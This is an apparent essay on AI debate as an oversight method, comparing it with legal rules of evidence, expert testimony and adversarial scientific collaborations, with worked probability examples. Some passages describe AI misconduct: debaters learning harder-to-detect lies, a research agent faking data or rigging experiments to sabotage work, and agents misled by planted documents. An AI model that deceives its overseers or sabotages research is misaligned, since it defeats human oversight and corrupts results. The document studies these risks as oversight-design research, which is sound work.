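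Both sides of this dispute imply that the judge should not accept a fact the debaters disagree about merely because Alice asserts it. Each debater is trying to win, and when they give opposite answers, at least one of them must be wrong. Even by Reid's standard, these are reasons to doubt what she says.

The dispute matters more for documents. Under Reid's rule, the judge would accept the contents of a laboratory notebook or journal article until Bob gave a specific reason to doubt them. Under Hume's, Alice would first have to show that notebooks or articles of that kind are usually accurate. Reid's rule needs far fewer checks and suits debate, where the opponent's job is to find reasons for doubt. It seems reasonable for carefully kept records that the debaters had no chance to alter. It is harder to defend for unfamiliar web pages, because researchers have easily planted false ones.

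### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most of this evidence is weaker when the experts are two copies of the same AI model.

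Goldman thought a layperson could learn something from experts' arguments without fully understanding them. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first is probably the better expert. He warned that a quick, fluent speaker could give the same impression without knowing more. Two copies of a model are equally fluent and know the same things, so if one argues better, it probably has the better case. The test therefore still works with models, and in this respect it works better than it does with people. It fails when both copies believe the same falsehood, because neither will object to it.

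The agreement of other experts is worth much less. Suppose a model is right about 90 percent of yes-or-no claims of a certain kind. If a second model with the same accuracy agrees, and their errors are independent, the claim is true with a probability of

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 98.8 percent.

If both models learned the answer from the same texts and always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 90 percent no matter how many more such models agree. Models from different companies probably fall in between, since much of their training text overlaps. Goldman similarly argued that when a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their number gives a layperson no evidence about whether he is right.

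Degrees and professional awards are one way to learn what qualified outsiders think of a person. For a model, the nearest equivalents are test scores and independent evaluators' reports. These can help a judge choose between two different models, but not between two copies of the same model, which share the same record. The judge can still use that record to decide how far to trust either copy on a subject. A model that often misreports medical papers deserves close checking whichever side it takes.

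The judge also can't use the debaters' interests to decide which one to trust, since both are trying to win. A bias that both copies share, such as a preference for whatever their training texts said most often, wouldn't show up in the debate. But it is useful to consider the interests behind the documents they cite. If a coffee company paid for one study of caffeine and a public agency paid for another, either debater can tell the judge.

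Goldman considered an expert's past record perhaps the best evidence of all. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Two copies of a model have the same record, so the judge can't use it to decide whether to believe Alice or Bob, but can use it to estimate how reliable the whole debate is. If later evidence supported the winner in 80 of the last 100 debates about drug trials, a verdict about another drug trial deserves roughly 80% confidence, as long as the new case resembles the earlier ones.

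When both debaters learned from the same texts, the judge can choose between them only by their arguments, and those arguments don't help where both debaters make the same error. To catch a shared error, the judge needs evidence from outside those texts.

### Ten articles, one study

Suppose Alice argues that morning coffee improves students' memory and cites ten sources, including newspaper stories, health blogs and a textbook. The software verifies every quote. Bob follows the references and finds that all ten depend on the experiment by Sherman and colleagues.

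Suppose the judge starts undecided and thinks the experiment was four times as likely to give this result if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true then move from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent. Ten independent experiments of the same quality, all with this result, would raise the odds to 4¹⁰:1, more than a million to one.

But a writer who copies a result repeats it whether the claim is true or false. Once the judge knows about the experiment, the weight of each article is

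P(article repeats the result | claim true) / P(article repeats the result | claim false) = 1.

Multiplying the odds by 1 ten times leaves them at 4:1. The ten articles count as one source, and the judge should be 80 percent confident rather than nearly certain.

Alice may reply that some of the writers checked the study before repeating it. Suppose nine careful writers would always repeat the result if the claim were true, but each would notice a problem and drop the story one time in five if it were false. Each article then has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If all nine checked independently and repeated the result, the odds rise to 4 × 1.25⁹, or about 30:1, which is 97 percent. Agreement among people who read the same study can therefore add evidence if they did their own checking.

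The reply fails if Alice chose the nine from a larger group. If a hundred such writers had looked at the study, about eighty would have repeated it even if the claim were false. Alice could then find nine articles whether or not the claim was true, so finding them is no evidence for it. Bob should ask how many writers considered the study and said nothing about it.

Sources can also overlap without copying each other's words. Two papers may analyse the same group of students, or two laboratories may use the same faulty memory test. A model's wrong answer may end up on a website, where a second model finds it and cites it as an outside source. The debaters may have learned the claim from the ten articles during training, in which case their confidence in it is not independent evidence.

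In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, several documents did not sway the agents much more than one did. That was right in a sense, but one document was often enough to mislead them. An agent that ignored every additional source would also fail to distinguish ten copies of one source from ten separate experiments.

### Tracing, counting and recording

A debater who cites a document should have to trace the claim to its origin, where someone observed the fact or recorded the data. Courts restrict second-hand statements for similar reasons. If Alice cites a newspaper story about an experiment, she should quote the paper that reports it. If she can't find the origin, the judge can still give the story some weight, but should not treat it as confirmation of anything else.

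The judge should then count origins instead of documents. Alice can list the origins she considers independent, and Bob can challenge any pair, for example by showing that they share data, staff, funding or an instrument. Two experiments with the same funder are still separate, but both may have a reason to err in the same direction. If the judge can make only one check, checking whether two apparently independent experiments are really the same one is more useful than checking the wording of an eleventh article.

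Finally, the judge should record what they took on trust. For the coffee debate, the record might look like this:

| Claim | What the judge checked | What the judge took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The paper reports that the morning students recalled 44 percent of the words with caffeine and 34 percent without | Software found the passage in a saved copy of the paper | That the saved copy matches the published paper |
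| The students really recalled those shares | Nothing | That the laboratory scored the tests and recorded the results correctly |
| Ten articles confirm the result | Bob traced all ten to the same experiment | Nothing, because the judge rejected the claim |

The hidden-story experiments could leave out the second line because a verified quote settled what had happened. In a debate about the real world, this line shows where a further check would be most useful. If the journal later withdraws the paper, the developers can also use the line to find every debate that relied on the paper and remove those verdicts from the training data.

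## What courts do with facts the judge cannot verify

Courts regularly make findings about events that the judge did not see. Suppose a cyclist sues the owner of a van, claiming the van ran a red light and hit her. In an adversarial system such as the American one, each side gathers evidence and challenges the other's, and a judge or jury decides. Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate, because experts in court explain their subjects to people who know nothing about them. Each of the main rules of evidence and procedure guards against a particular failure, and designers of AI debate could adapt most of these rules.

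### Burden and standard of proof

If the evidence doesn't show what colour the light was, the court still has to give a judgment. The burden of proof determines who loses, which is normally the side that asked the court to act, here the cyclist. Without this rule, people could win by making claims that nobody can disprove. The standard of proof is how sure the judge or jury has to be. A civil claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

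The right standard depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, a the cost of wrongly accepting it and b the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)a < pb, or

p > a / (a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. However, courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.

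In a debate, the counterpart is a rule that a leaf claim fails unless the debater who asserts it supports it. When a conclusion needs several facts, a claimant can meet the civil standard on each one and still probably be wrong overall, as the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in 1977. If the cyclist has to prove three independent facts and each is 70 percent likely, the probability that all three are true is only 0.7³, or about 34 percent. A debate judge can avoid accepting such a conclusion by combining the probabilities of the leaf claims instead of ruling yes or no on each.

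### Authentication and chain of custody

To use a video of the collision as evidence, the cyclist has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what she says it is. This guards against forged or mixed-up evidence. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 901, she needs only enough support for a reasonable juror to find the video genuine, and a witness who was there can usually provide it. For items that are easy to swap or alter, such as a blood sample, lawyers also present a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the item.

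A debate can do the same with saved copies of documents and a log of who had access to them. A verified quote is also a form of authentication and has the same limit. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a certificate can show that a result came from a certain computer system without showing that the result is reliable.

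The committee is also considering what to do about deepfakes, realistic recordings or images made with AI. Under its working draft of a new Rule 901(c), a party who calls an item a deepfake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. The side offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. A debate could use the same two steps. Bob could not use up the checking budget by calling every document a forgery, but if he gave a specific reason for doubt, Alice would have to prove that her document is genuine.

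The first step is difficult if a forgery leaves no visible trace. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Nobody has established that AI produced it, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa also lists eight signs that the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, proposed as grounds for a challenge. At most two of them concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The others include missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and conflicts with other evidence. A designer should therefore keep each document's history as well as its contents.

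Courts have seen few disputes over deepfakes so far. In a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, 15 of the 931 judges who replied reported a deepfake challenge. Brinsa points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed.

### Hearsay and cross-examination

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. If a police officer testifies that a bystander said the light was red, nobody can ask the bystander where she was standing or whether she knows anyone involved. The hearsay rule generally excludes such statements, with many exceptions. One covers records a business routinely keeps, since its staff need them to be accurate.

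Requiring Alice to trace a claim to its origin serves the same purpose in a debate. The judge could make an exception for routine records made before the dispute began. The requirement should also apply when an expert passes on another person's work. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert told a jury about a drug test that another analyst had done. The Supreme Court held that presenting the absent analyst's statements in this way violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses.

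Cross-examination lets the opposing side question a witness to expose lies, mistakes and vague answers. Federal courts can also keep witnesses outside while others testify, so that they don't adjust their stories to fit what they hear. Similarly, in debate experiments by Barnes and colleagues, a debater could question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which did not know what the opponent had said since. This makes it hard for the opponent to change the meaning of a word partway through the debate.

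Questioning a debater is less useful when the dispute is about an event the debater never observed. Courts separate the lawyer, whose speeches are not evidence, from the witness, who reports what they saw. In AI debate, the same model often both argues and reports facts. The judge should treat what it says as argument and look for evidence elsewhere.

### Disclosure, perjury and judicial notice

Disclosure rules stop a party from hiding unfavourable evidence. The cyclist can demand the van's repair records, and an American prosecutor must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused. If a party destroys evidence, the court may let the jury assume that it was unfavourable. Designers can require debaters to share everything they retrieved, along with failed searches and experiments that contradicted their claims, and let the judge assume that a missing log was unfavourable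 too.

The threat of prosecution for perjury discourages witnesses from lying under oath. Similarly, a debater in training could lose reward for a false statement of fact if someone discovers the falsehood. The penalty should apply only to statements the debater has marked as fact, so that the debater remains free to suggest possibilities.

Judicial notice lets a federal judge accept a fact, such as the time of sunset, without evidence if it is generally known in the court's area or easy to confirm from a source that nobody can reasonably question. This saves the time and expense of proving the obvious. The judge in an AI debate could likewise accept facts confirmed by a short list of reference works, but should not treat a fact as settled just because the debaters agree on it.

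### Expert witnesses

Ordinary witnesses mainly report what they perceived, but an expert can give an opinion on something the jury doesn't understand. The American judge Learned Hand pointed out in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors lack the necessary knowledge, yet ask the same jurors to choose between experts who disagree.

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to screen scientific testimony before the jury hears it. In that case, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on laboratory and animal studies and on a new analysis of the published data. The Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether a method has been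 tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results, what standards control its use and whether scientists generally accept it.

Rule 702 now requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A debate can apply similar conditions by having one judge screen technical evidence and another decide the question. The second judge then never sees a persuasive result from a method with no known error rate.

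### What the screening missed

Two reports found that courts had admitted much weak forensic evidence. In 2009 the US National Research Council concluded that, among forensic methods, only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. It also thought the adversarial process was poorly suited to settling scientific questions.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) followed in 2016 with estimates of how often examiners declare a match between samples from different sources. For fingerprints, the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. For bullets and cartridge cases, it could be as high as 1 in 46, according to the only suitably designed study. The FBI had used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which its examiners found two hairs indistinguishable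 under a microscope. In 9 of those cases, the hairs came from different people. PCAST found no scientific basis for identifying people by bite marks.

Opposing lawyers often failed to expose these weaknesses. Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld (2009) read the trial transcripts of 137 people who were convicted after forensic analysts testified against them and later cleared by DNA tests. In 82 of the trials, the prosecution's analysts drew conclusions that the science did not support. Defence lawyers rarely challenged these conclusions and rarely had their own experts. Garrett and Neufeld studied only known wrongful convictions, so their figures don't measure how often this happens in all trials. The cases still show that having an opponent is not enough if the opponent lacks the knowledge or money to respond. In AI debate, two copies of a model are evenly matched, but they may both accept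 the same invalid method.

The PCAST findings helped bring about a change to Rule 702. Capra recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, who co-chaired the PCAST project, asked whether the committee could change a comma in the rule as an excuse to attach a long note on forensic evidence. Capra said it could not, but the report convinced him that the committee needed to act.

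Before the amendment took effect on December 1, 2023, many courts had been leaving doubts about reliability to the jury. According to Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*, the party calling an expert must now show the court that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method, a requirement meant to stop experts from claiming more than a method can show. Open Casebook records more than 500 comments on the proposal. Many were hostile, mostly because of the phrase "preponderance of the evidence", the legal term for "more likely than not".

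### Judges and jurors with conflicting experts

Many judges have struggled with the scientific part of screening. In a survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001), most supported screening, but only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and about as few understood error rates. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) asked Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study, and gave different judges versions of varying quality. Neither serious design flaws nor peer review significantly affected their decisions.

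An opposing expert may not help jurors much either. Lora Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's research varied. Some jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained the flaws in that research. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling good research from bad. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) found that an expert's credentials made testimony more persuasive only when the testimony was hard to understand.

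Real jurors hear live witnesses and discuss the case together, so they may do better than these mock jurors. Even so, the results suggest that a correct objection in a debate may lower the judge's trust in both sides without showing which is right. A designer can test for this by giving judges debates about good and bad studies and measuring whether the objections help judges tell the studies apart.

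When experts conflict, a federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, whom both sides may question. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about a fifth of judges had ever done so, and the outcomes of those cases almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice. An AI debate could likewise call on a human specialist or a third model, though a copy of the debaters' own model would not be neutral. This expert would then largely decide the question, so the expert's errors would matter more than anything the debaters say.

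Australian courts often question experts together. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write down where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side, answer the judge's questions and may question each other. This quickly shows whether they disagree about the data, the method or a value judgement. AI debaters could begin with a similar joint list, so that the judge checks only facts that help explain the disagreement.

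### Evidence from machines

A party can avoid Rule 702's tests for expert witnesses by offering a machine's output without an expert. For example, a technician might run a facial recognition system and report a match without knowing how the system works. In 2025 the federal committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same tests to such output.

The rule is not in force as of late 2026. After public comment, the committee decided in May not to advance it and redrafted it for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the objections to the original rule.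 Some lawyers feared that it would apply to ordinary location data and security footage, or that only rich parties could afford the experts. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered the problem.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving work on AI rules altogether. Ontario is going ahead with draft civil rules that cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

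Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has suggested another solution, which is to treat a chatbot's statement as hearsay, as if the witness were repeating what another person had said. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not fit, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

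Under the committee's draft note on Rule 707, a court would ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether someone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output. It would also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have had access to the system. Even if the rule never takes effect, designers can ask the same questions before letting a model's output settle a factual leaf claim.

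### When better evidence makes decisions worse

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competing parties can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right decision. In their model, the parties can prove any true fact they reveal, and whenever the decision would be wrong, at least one of them gains by correcting it. This supports using debate for facts that debaters can prove to the judge, but not for facts they know and can't prove.

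*The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) studies people who have both verifiable and unverifiable information. A doctor, for instance, relies on test results that a court can see and on an examination that it can't. Some doctors are honest, while others are biased towards treating everyone. If a treatment fails, the court uses the test results to decide whether to punish the doctor. The fear of punishment can lead an honest doctor to ignore the examination, and more accurate tests can make this worse.

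In a simplified example, half of all patients would benefit from a risky treatment and half would be harmed. The test is right for 80 percent of patients and the examination for 90 percent, with independent errors. An honest doctor should follow the examination. Out of 100 patients, that means treating 45 who benefit and 5 who are harmed, a net gain of 40 if a benefit counts as 1 and a harm as −1. To restrain biased doctors, the court fines any doctor whose treatment harms a patient when the test result was against treatment. The fine counts as −1.1.

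When only the examination favours treatment, the treatment works 69.2 percent of the time. The honest doctor expects 0.692 − 0.308 × 2.1 ≈ 0.05 from treating, and so still treats. If the test improves to 85 percent, the treatment still works for most of these patients (61.4 percent), but the honest doctor expects 0.614 − 0.386 × 2.1 ≈ −0.20 and now treats only when both results are favourable. The net gain falls to 37.5. The court would have to cut the fine below about 0.6 for the honest doctor to treat these patients again. A fine that low would not deter a biased doctor, who gains 1 from every treatment and would treat even when both results were unfavourable.

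Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the law sets the best possible maximum punishment. But in their model, more accurate unverifiable information always improves decisions. They also discuss work by Lester and others (2012), in which a fact-finder who wants to save effort relies on weak evidence that is easy to assess, so excluding that evidence can help.

The theorem assumes honest doctors, so it doesn't apply directly to AI debaters trained only to win. But rewarding debaters only for what the judge can check may have a similar effect. Suppose thousands of cases that Alice can't show have given her good reason to believe a drug works, while the one study she can quote found no effect. If judges nearly always side with the study, training will teach her to say the drug doesn't work. Making quotes easier to verify could strengthen that habit. To detect it, developers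 can test debaters on questions where the checkable evidence is misleading and the developers know the answer.

### What a training setup can copy

A lawyer has to argue for the client, but Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their side, so no debater has to deceive the judge. Debaters can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. Human judges may find that rule unnatural, since competitive debaters normally lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

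Developers can copy only part of a court's power to compel documents. They can record everything a debater reads and writes, which is more than a court can demand of most witnesses. But they can't order a laboratory to hand over its notebooks or a company to release its sales figures unless the owner agreed beforehand. Knowledge stored in a model's parameters isn't a document, and asking the model for it produces only another statement.

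Punishment also works differently in AI debate. A witness may tell the truth for fear of prison or a ruined career. A debater faces neither, but developers can reduce its reward when it lies, which makes similar statements less likely in later debates. If both debaters are copies of one model, the change affects both. Like perjury, a lie in a debate is penalized only if someone detects it, so training may also produce lies that are harder to find.

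Developers can easily copy the burden of proof for decisions about what to do. A university considering free coffee before lectures can decide against it until someone shows that it helps. But that decision doesn't mean that coffee has no effect, and developers should not train a model as if it did. If debaters fail to prove 1,000 claims and 400 are true, recording all 1,000 as false puts 400 errors into the training data. It also teaches debaters to deny whatever nobody can prove. Unlike a court, which must rule for one side, developers can leave unproven claims undecided.

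## Letting debaters propose experiments

Many of the facts that AI debaters dispute are general, so somebody can produce new evidence about them, whereas a court has to decide from evidence that already exists. If no camera recorded the traffic light, nobody can repeat the collision to see what colour it was. But Alice and Bob still disagree about whether a term of coffee would raise examination marks, and they could help the judge most by designing an experiment to test this.

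### From a disagreement to a test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Each debater states what result it expects, and with what probability.
2. They agree on a test for which their predictions differ.
3. They write down the analysis in advance, including what to measure, whom to exclude and what counts as a positive result.
4. Someone whom neither debater controls runs the test and reports the result.
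5. The judge uses the stated probabilities to update.

Suppose a positive result means that the coffee group's average mark beats the other group's by an agreed margin. Alice says that if coffee works, the trial has a 90 percent chance of a positive result. Bob says that if coffee does nothing, luck will still produce one 20 percent of the time. A judge who starts at even odds should then believe Alice's claim with probability

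0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82 percent after a positive result, and

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11 percent after a negative one.

The result is informative because the debaters' predictions, 90 and 20 percent, are far apart. Suppose instead that Bob thinks free coffee will make students grateful and they will work harder, so he puts the chance of a positive result at 85 percent. A positive result would then move the judge only to 51 percent. The debaters should look for a better test, and an easy one here is to give the other group decaffeinated coffee.

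A bigger trial also helps. If coffee raises marks by a fifth of a standard deviation, a trial needs about 450 students to have a 90 percent chance of a positive result, with a 20 percent chance of one if coffee does nothing. With about 860 students, the debaters could set a stricter margin that would be met by chance only 5 percent of the time. A positive result would then raise the judge's confidence that coffee works to 95 percent, but a negative one would still leave it at about 10 percent.

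A debater who expects to lose has a reason to make its prediction less definite. If Bob said 60 percent instead of 20, a positive result would leave the judge only 60 percent confident in Alice's claim. A negative result would also help him less, leaving her claim at 20 percent instead of 11, but he would accept that if he thought a negative result unlikely. Alice should therefore be able to challenge his figure. In this trial she can do so by calculating the chance of a lucky positive from the number of students, the spread of their marks and the agreed margin.

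The figures mean little unless the analysis is written down before the trial. Suppose Alice may look at marks in five subjects after the trial and report whichever favours her. If each subject independently has a 20 percent chance of showing a positive result by luck, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Even if Alice were certain to find a positive result when coffee works, finding one would raise the judge's confidence that coffee works to no more than 60 percent.

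The fourth step is necessary because a debater with access to the instruments could falsify the readings. It is also the step designers may be most tempted to skip, because AI systems can run many software experiments themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarising a safety case by Buhl and colleagues, describes an AI agent that does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. Another version of the model then debates whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developers hold several such debates and use the paper only if it passes them all. UK AISI lists faked data and misleading experimental set-ups among the ways the agent could sabotage the work. A debate about the paper could expose a misleading set-up, but to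 expose faked data the debaters would need records of the experiment that the agent could not alter, or a second run by someone else.

### When a test is worth its cost

A test is worth paying for only if some result would change what the judge or the developers do. Suppose a university would gain $100,000 from free coffee if coffee improves marks, and lose $100,000 if it doesn't. At even odds, the expected gain is zero. With the trial, the university can offer coffee only after a positive result. Coffee works and the trial is positive 45 percent of the time, while coffee fails and the trial is positive 10 percent of the time, so the expected gain is

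0.45 × $100,000 − 0.10 × $100,000 = $35,000.

The university should pay up to $35,000 for the trial, less whatever it loses by waiting.

If the university were 95 percent sure that coffee works, a negative result would leave it 70 percent sure. It would still offer the coffee, so the trial would be worth nothing. This trial can change the decision only if the university starts out between about 18 and 89 percent sure. Before approving a test, a judge can therefore ask what they would do after each result, and reject the test if they would do the same thing either way.

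The calculation is different for verdicts used in training. A judge who must pick a winner at even odds is wrong half the time, and the trial would reduce that error rate to 15 percent. Few developers would spend thousands of dollars to correct one verdict. They might pay for the trial if its result settled hundreds of debates about the same claim or showed that a whole class of verdicts was unreliable. For other verdicts, they need cheap tests, such as running a program.

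### Two theories of consciousness

Scientists call this kind of arrangement an adversarial collaboration. In one of the largest, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself. Its supporters expect to find that network mainly towards the back of the brain.

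Supporters of the global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness first met with neutral researchers in Seattle in March 2018. They agreed on predictions, a design and criteria for passing or failing. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which the rival theorists co-wrote, set out the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature* in April 2025.

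The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measured the magnetic fields produced by the brains of another 102, and recorded from electrodes already inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. For the first two groups, they tuned the analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

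| Question | IIT prediction | GNWT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about the image? | Mainly the back of the brain, with nothing extra from the front | The prefrontal cortex must hold it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects. Only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked the duration. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses |
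| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither prediction |

The researchers then tried another measure of synchronisation, which gave results in line with GNWT and against IIT. They called this analysis exploratory because it was not the agreed test. It also used data from only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Without an agreed test, a supporter of GNWT could have chosen this measure after seeing the data and presented the third prediction as a success.

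Neutral teams carried out the research, but keeping them fully separate from the theories' proponents can be hard. The Cogitate Consortium's list of contributions, for example, names Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as head of the Wisconsin site, one of those that recorded from patients. Other people collected and analysed that site's data.

### Why the experiment did not end the dispute

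Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories, but they left the verdict to readers. They also let each side publish its own interpretation. IIT's proponents wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim about the back of the brain, though they accepted that only the first two of the three predictions were supported. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, GNWT's proponents have also published their reading of the data.

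Relations had already soured. In September 2023, the year the consortium first presented its findings, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. The experiment did help settle an old bet about whether science would have found the seat of consciousness in the brain by then. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts how Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and proponent of IIT, conceded the bet to a philosopher. The rival theories are still in contention, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which Koch and Tononi co-authored, sets out a further test in monkeys and mice.

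People can reasonably keep disagreeing after a test they agreed on, because a prediction usually depends on assumptions beyond the theory itself. For example, the Cogitate experiment tested where in the brain each theory's mechanism should be. Ferrante and colleagues recognised that a theorist could keep the theory and place its mechanism elsewhere in the brain.

Two people can update correctly on the same experimental result and still disagree about the theory being tested. Suppose a prediction is sure to come true if a theory and one extra assumption are both right, and comes true 20 percent of the time otherwise. Everyone gives the extra assumption a 60 percent chance of being right. If the theory is right, the prediction fails 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time, and if the theory is wrong, it fails 80 percent of the time. After a failure, a neutral judge who began with 50 percent confidence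 in the theory should fall to 29 percent. A supporter who began at 90 percent should fall only to 78 percent, and will mostly blame the extra assumption, lowering their confidence in it from 60 to 13 percent.

This matters less in a debate than in science, because the judge can rule without the loser's consent. But the judge needs to know before the test how much a failed prediction should count against the claim. The debaters should therefore list the extra assumptions in advance and treat each as a claim the opponent can dispute. A debater who has accepted an assumption can't then drop it to escape a bad result.

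Cogitate also shows why pass or fail criteria are not enough. The consortium decided beforehand which predictions mattered most to each theory, but it had no formula for combining results from three kinds of measurement, and it called for one. Probabilities like Alice's 90 percent and Bob's 20 percent would provide that formula, at least for a narrow claim, but experts would give very different probabilities for a broad theory.

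A designer should also allow for both debaters being wrong. PsyPost mentions a 2024 count of more than 200 theories of consciousness. With that many theories, a failed prediction by one side is only weak evidence for the other. The judge should therefore assign some probability to "neither", and the debaters should say what result would support it.

### AI systems that argue before the laboratory tests

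Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, uses argument to decide which ideas are worth testing experimentally. A scientist describes a research goal, and a group of AI agents generates, reviews and improves hypotheses. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares the hypotheses in pairs. It simulates a scientific debate over several turns to choose between the leading hypotheses, but makes only a single quick comparison for weaker ones.

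The winner takes rating points from the loser under the Elo system used in chess, and beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. On the usual Elo scale, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76 percent of their comparisons. Google's researchers found that higher-rated answers were more often correct on difficult science questions with known answers. For a new hypothesis, though, the rating shows only which ideas a language model prefers.

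The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Laboratory tests provided the evidence on whether it was right, and some of the drugs worked against leukaemia cells. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that human experts guided this work and chose which experiments to prioritise. It says the results support the hypotheses tested but don't show that the drugs help patients or that the software can run experiments on its own.

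*Nature* published the co-scientist paper on May 19, 2026, together with one on Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that candidates from the two systems held up in cell tests for leukaemia and an eye disease. Robin can also analyse data from certain kinds of experiment, so it helps decide what a result means. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses as largely straightforward, since each is that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. This also suits them to debate, because the two sides can easily agree on what would count as success.

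*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research described in November, comes closer to the five steps. In each round, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs and selects the four with the highest Elo ratings. Before looking at the numbers, the system logs a prediction that would distinguish each hypothesis from its rivals, along with the data and the outcome to measure. It then checks whether the question can be answered with the patient data before calculating the size and direction of the effect. It reports separately any effect that runs opposite to the prediction, which makes failures hard to hide. But it tests its hypotheses on existing patient data and runs the analysis itself, so no independent party carries out the fourth step.

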